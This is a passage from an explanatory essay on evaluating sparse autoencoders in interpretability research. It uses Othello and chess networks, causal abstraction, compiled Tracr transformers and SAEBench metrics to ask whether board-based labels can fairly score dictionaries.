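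Many of the networks also start to fail abruptly once a game exceeds 150 moves, the maximum length in training. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't use a board representation that is independent of game length. But a network of this type learns a separate vector for each position in the sequence, and it was not trained on the later positions. It could therefore fail even if it had tracked the board correctly up to that point.

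### Can a flexible enough edit prove anything?

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to interventions. It examines causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers choose a variable in the algorithm and a reversible map that converts the network's activations into new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold the variable. The researchers swap those coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and check whether the network's output changes the way the algorithm's output would.

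The trouble is that a flexible map can do part of the algorithm's work. In the toy network, *s* is the side to move and *o* is the owner of D4, and the output depends only on ownership. Now rewrite these two numbers as

*φ*(*s*, *o*) = (*s*, *s* × *o*)

The second coordinate is the disc's colour, and multiplying it by *s* gives *o*. To make the disc black, we set the second coordinate to +1, which gives *o* = *s*. The disc is then "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's, as a black disc should be. Every such edit works, so the test would suggest that the network uses colour, although we built it to use only ownership.

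Sutter and colleagues prove, much more generally, that one can align a network with any algorithm for its task if the map can be any reversible function. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activations produce each possible output. It also requires a countable set of inputs and enough units to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the activations then identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable from them and find new activations that give the required output.

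Their experiments also included networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier. A flexible map achieved perfect scores on held-out examples even when the models were randomly initialised. Since these models had learned nothing, the map must have supplied the solution.

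Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. In the same task, linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model. The restriction also separates ownership from colour in the toy network. Turning a white disc black means adding 2 to *o* on Black's turn and subtracting 2 on White's, and no fixed vector does both. So the success of one ownership vector for both players is more informative than the gradient method's similar success.

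Using only linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear test will miss it, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are stored that way. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for better scores. The theorem does not establish that one can learn such a map from limited data or that it works on new inputs, so testing on new kinds of positions helps to exclude some maps. It can't exclude *φ*, because *φ* is correct for every position.

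Still, the architecture of a transformer gives a reason to favour linear variables. Its attention heads and neurons start by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so they can read a linear variable directly but need extra steps to read a product. Nanda and colleagues suggest this as one reason why linear representations emerge. For Othello-GPT, "uses ownership" is therefore best understood to mean that later layers can read the board most easily in terms of ownership. The network also depends on colour in the weaker sense that changing a disc's colour changes its owner.

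### Comparing networks instead of probing them

Yuan and Søgaard avoid labels. They object that probes can pick up spurious correlations, don't show how a network arranges information as a whole, and detect only some of the properties that matter. Instead, they compared the last-layer activations of different language models on the same Othello games. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured the cosine similarity between the mapped vectors and the real ones. One version of the map was learned from matching positions in 1,000 games, and another without matched pairs.

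The similarities were high, from about 0.69 to 0.97 across the pairs of models and types of game. Yuan and Søgaard regard this as stronger evidence for a learned board than probes provide. But they trained the models in this comparison on only 20,000 games. On randomly generated games, models with that much training made an illegal top prediction between 24% and 38% of the time, so they had not fully learned the rules. Yuan and Søgaard also do not report similarities for untrained models, which would show how much of the match comes from giving both models the same moves.

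A high similarity also doesn't identify the shared variables. Two models could match because both represent the board, or because both represent the latest move and the stage of the game. A linear map could in principle distinguish a model that stores ownership from one that stores colour, since no single linear map can convert ownership into colour for both players' turns. But the average similarity over whole activation vectors could stay high even if the ownership and colour parts failed to match. Researchers would again need labels for the board to find out which parts match.

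## What can board-based scores still show, and what could replace them?

People who design sparse autoencoders often only need to know which of two dictionaries is better. Board-based scores might be enough for that even if the labels are flawed, because every dictionary is scored against the same labels on the same network. A mistake that affects all dictionaries equally doesn't change their order. For example, dividing Othello coverage by 192 labels instead of 128 lowers every score by a third but doesn't change the ranking.

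### The case for keeping the scores

Without labels, researchers usually rely on two other numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active at once. Loss recovered measures how well the network still predicts moves when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A value of 0 means the network predicts no better than it would with the activations set to zero, and 1 means it predicts as well as it does with the real ones. Neither number depends on what individual latents detect.

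A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of three popular designs on artificial activations, each made from about 20 of 3,200 known directions. The designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found a similar problem with a design called Matching Pursuit, which improved its reconstruction by exploiting noise from overlapping features without learning the features themselves.

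Board scores can detect differences that L0 and loss recovered miss. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on those two measures, but the larger ones scored higher on coverage and board reconstruction. Board scores were highest for dictionaries that reconstruct activations efficiently with few latents, and when the researchers inspected the latents themselves, those dictionaries also had the ones that made most sense to them.

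The board scores are clearly sensitive to dictionary size, but that doesn't prove that larger dictionaries describe the network better. Adding latents can raise coverage and never lowers it. Karvonen and colleagues expected larger dictionaries to be better because they have more capacity, but *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out that they often do worse on practical tasks, because general latents break up into specialised ones.

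### When the errors don't cancel out

Suppose a dictionary's score is its true quality minus a penalty for not fitting the labels. If dictionary A scores 0.05 more than dictionary B, A is better only if B's penalty exceeds A's by less than 0.05. Anyone who defends board scores as a way to compare dictionaries is assuming that the penalties are about equal.

They can be very unequal if one design favours configurations of pieces over single squares. Take the earlier example of 40 positions, with a white knight on f3, a white pawn on e4, both or neither in 10 positions each. One dictionary has a latent for each piece. Another has a latent for each configuration: both pieces, the knight alone and the pawn alone. We can score both dictionaries against labels for pieces or labels for configurations:

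| | Coverage, piece labels | Reconstruction, piece labels | Coverage, configuration labels | Reconstruction, configuration labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per piece | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One latent per configuration | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the example, the choice of labels determines which dictionary has the higher coverage, even though every label is true of the board whenever it applies and every latent is perfectly consistent. If the network stores configurations, the more faithful dictionary scores lower under the standard labels.

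Comparisons are therefore safest between dictionaries that divide the board in similar ways, such as two training runs of the same design. Even changing the strength of the sparsity penalty could make a comparison less reliable, because a stronger penalty favors merging pieces that often appear together.

Researchers can check the assumption by scoring the same dictionaries with several reasonable label sets. If the dictionaries rank in the same order each time, the choice of labels probably isn't responsible for the ranking. If the order changes, researchers need evidence about the network before they can say which dictionary is better.

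### A new design that made no difference in chess

Matryoshka SAEs are a useful test because their designers set out to change how dictionaries divide concepts. An ordinary large dictionary can show absorption, where a latent for words beginning with E doesn't activate on "elephant" because a more specific latent activates instead. A Matryoshka dictionary consists of nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activations without the latents outside it. The smallest group has too few latents to specialise, so it should learn general concepts and keep them intact.

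*Matryoshka* reports results for such dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The largest had 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest of which had 2,048. With an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a similar design without nesting. Identifying a word's first letter took one latent on average in the Matryoshka dictionary, compared with three in BatchTopK. Reconstruction was slightly worse, with 70% of the variance explained instead of 72%.

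On the chess network, however, neither coverage nor board reconstruction showed a clear difference between Matryoshka and four other designs. They all performed about equally well with an L0 of up to 150, and Matryoshka did somewhat worse at higher values. The researchers suggest that this is because the chess network's activations have only 512 numbers, so 150 active latents take up a large share of its capacity, about 29%. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, so even the highest L0 tested there, 320, is only about 14%.

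This may explain the drop at high L0, but not why the designs scored alike at L0 below 150. If ordinary dictionaries have low coverage because their training merges pieces into configurations, a design that discourages merging should have raised coverage. Perhaps the chess network itself stores configurations, or nesting changed little in such a small network. The scores may also be too coarse to detect the change. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the result on Gemma-2-2B doesn't settle whether Matryoshka is better for chess.

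### Does a good board score predict usefulness?

Cao and colleagues tested eight kinds of dictionary on detecting illegal moves, a task that doesn't require labelling any latents. Their detector looks for unusually short steps between the activations at consecutive moves, comparing the four steps from a given move onwards with the four before it. They applied this detector to the latents of each dictionary.

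The best dictionary, a design called Gated SAE, raised the detector's AUROC from about 0.68 on the raw activations to 0.75. Several, but not all, of the other dictionaries also beat the raw activations. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94, so the dictionaries recovered only a modest part of the available information.

Board scores indirectly influenced the choice of these dictionaries. For each design, Cao and colleagues found the settings with the best average of coverage, board reconstruction, loss recovered and variance explained. They averaged the L0 of these eight settings, which came to 219, and then picked the dictionary of each design with the L0 closest to that, regardless of its scores.

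Reconstruction scores vary widely among these eight dictionaries, so one could check whether dictionaries with better board scores are also better at detection. Cao and colleagues don't report that comparison. With only eight dictionaries, it would have limited power, since a rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

Even a perfect board score may not help. A dictionary with such a score could have one latent for "mine" and one for "theirs" on each square, all with activations of 0 or 1. Suppose the board has 20 discs and a legal move flips two of them. Those two are "theirs" before and after the move, because the turn also passes, so their latents don't change. The other 18 discs switch owner labels, which changes two latents each, and the new disc turns on one more. In total, 37 latents change, so the step has length √37 ≈ 6.1.

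Now suppose the player makes an illegal move on an empty square and flips nothing. All 20 discs switch labels, so 41 latents change and the step has length √41 ≈ 6.4. This is longer than the legal move's step, but the detector treats a shorter step as the sign of an illegal move. With a dictionary that has perfect coverage, the detector would therefore rank the two moves in the wrong order at the move itself.

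The example assumes that the network updates the board in the usual way after an illegal move. If it does, the earlier suggestion that the steps are short because illegal moves leave less of the board to update can't be right, at least for ownership. The detector probably works because of something the board labels don't cover.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers can build a network around variables they have chosen instead of inferring the variables of an existing network. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a working transformer. Each variable in the program gets its own part of the residual stream, so researchers know what the network represents.

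*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) gives an example with two programs that detect the letter "a" followed immediately by "b". One uses a single rule for the pair, while the other computes "the previous letter is a" and "the current letter is b" separately and then combines them. The networks compiled from these programs give the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 sequences of one to four letters made up of "a" and "b". Because their behaviour is identical, it can't show which variables each network contains, but we can find these in the programs.

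The drawback is that compiled networks are unlike trained ones. Tracr reserves space for each variable in every layer, even where the program doesn't need it, and keeps variables separate. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to estimate the number of features in networks that reverse a sequence. The compiled network occupies 45 dimensions, but the estimate settled at 12 features for both compiled networks and networks trained from scratch.

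Such tidy networks may be too easy a test. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect AUROC of 1.0 for finding the relevant parts of attention heads in all four compiled networks it used. Once a method has a perfect score, the test can't show whether another method is better. The Tracr paper recommends treating these tests as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

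Later projects try to make the weights more realistic. *InterpBench* (2024) offers 86 transformers that researchers trained to carry out known computations. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and rewarded the network for responding as the intended computation would. However, they specified the computation only at the level of whole components such as attention heads, and left the finer detail needed to test sparse autoencoders for future work.

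This kind of training often fails, too. For *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), researchers tried to add networks for 30 more programs. They rejected 21 because the trained network didn't reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one because the program took too long to compile. The remaining eight may be unusually easy to learn, which would make the benchmark less representative.

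Someone could compile an Othello program that tracks ownership and check whether a dictionary finds the program's variables. This would fairly test the dictionary method, but it wouldn't show which variables Othello-GPT learned.

### Dictionaries built from variables that work

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) use an ordinary trained network, but test their labels on it before using them to judge a dictionary. They study how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a ticket to", where the answer is "Anna". They describe each sentence by the repeated name, the other name, and the order in which the two names first appear.

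For each value of these variables, they averaged the activations over all sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. This gave one vector per value, and together these vectors form a supervised dictionary. To change a name inside the network, they subtracted the vector for the old name and added the one for the new name. They compared the result with that of swapping in the entire activation from a sentence that really had the new name. The network's predictions agreed more than 80% of the time. (For the repeated name this is less impressive, because the predictions often agreed without any edit.)

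In Othello, this editing test would have ruled out colour as a label and kept ownership before anyone used either to score a dictionary. In the toy network for D4, the two numbers are the side to move *s* and the owner *o*. A black disc corresponds to (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), which average to (0, 0) if they are equally common. The overall average is also (0, 0), so the vector for "black" is zero and adding it does nothing. A disc that is "mine" corresponds to (+1, +1) or (−1, +1), so its vector is (0, +1), and adding a multiple of it changes the owner.

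Makelov and colleagues then measured how many latents of a sparse autoencoder they had to change to get the same effect. An algorithm chose the latents separately for each sentence, regardless of what they meant. A dictionary could therefore do well without one latent per name, so the test depends less on labels than coverage does.

In autoencoders trained on sentences from the task, editing two to six latents could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that wasn't repeated. Autoencoders trained on general web text often needed edits to 32 or more latents for a clear effect. The web-text autoencoders did no better than autoencoders trained on the task with their dictionary directions fixed at random, which suggests that their latents gave little useful control over this task.

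The method requires a good understanding of the task, which here came from earlier research on the same network. The method still scores a dictionary by whether it can change variables that people chose. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they could overlook useful dictionaries that divide the task differently.

### Scoring a dictionary by its use

The remaining option is to ask whether a dictionary helps with some practical task. SAEBench, the most common collection of tests for language-model dictionaries, includes several scores of this kind:

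- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a property of a text, such as its language, using only a few latents.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks that this harms recognition of that category but not of others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as texts in which all doctors are men, and checks whether removing the latents for gender corrects the bias.

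*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested these scores on dictionaries trained on artificial activations with known features. The table shows the rank correlation between some of the scores and how closely each dictionary's directions matched the true ones. A good score should have a correlation close to 1.

| Score | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 16 latents, for combinations of features | +0.87 |
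| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 |

SCR failed an even simpler test. Chanin built a perfect dictionary from the true features, but SCR with 10 latents removed ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries. On Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training when 500 latents were removed, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Chanin recommends against using either score.

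That weakens part of the case for Matryoshka dictionaries, because SCR and TPP are two of the scores on which they did best. They also beat BatchTopK on sparse probing at every level of sparsity, and Chanin's audit doesn't affect the evidence from their lower absorption rate. But the fact that Matryoshka and BatchTopK dictionaries got similar results in chess is now weaker evidence against the board scores.

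Sparse probing has limits as well. When Chanin used it to detect single known features with 16 latents, nearly every trained dictionary scored above 0.99, although their true quality varied considerably. Small differences between designs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B, with three random starting points each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of them were basic reconstruction measures. On several of the other measures, a different variant scored best for each starting point. Picking the best variant after training each one only once would have been mostly random.

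Use-based scores still depend partly on labels. Someone has to decide which professions, languages or biases to test, and sparse probing, like coverage, gives higher scores for latents that match the chosen categories. Chanin also needed artificial data with known features to find out which scores to trust, and real language models may store features differently.

Board games could support a use-based score that depends less on labels. Researchers could choose a disc, count how many latents they have to change before the network treats it as the other player's, and check the resulting moves against the rules. They would still choose which change to make, but a dictionary could score well whether its latents represented squares, configurations or something nobody has named, as long as changing a few of them was enough.
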